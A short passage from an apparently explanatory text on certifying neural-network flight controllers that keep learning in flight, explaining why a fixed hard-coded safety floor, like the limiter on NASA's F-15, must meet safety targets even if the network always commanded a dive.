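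The FAA treats networks that keep learning in flight as a research topic and says that assurance would have to address the learning process itself. The first update would invalidate the evidence for the learned floor's main claim. The hard-coded floor's six claims could still hold, because the floor can stay fixed while the network's weights change, as the limiter around the learning network on NASA's F-15 did. But engineers could no longer rely on the network to rarely issue unsafe commands, so the monitor would have to meet the target even if the network commanded a dive on every flight.
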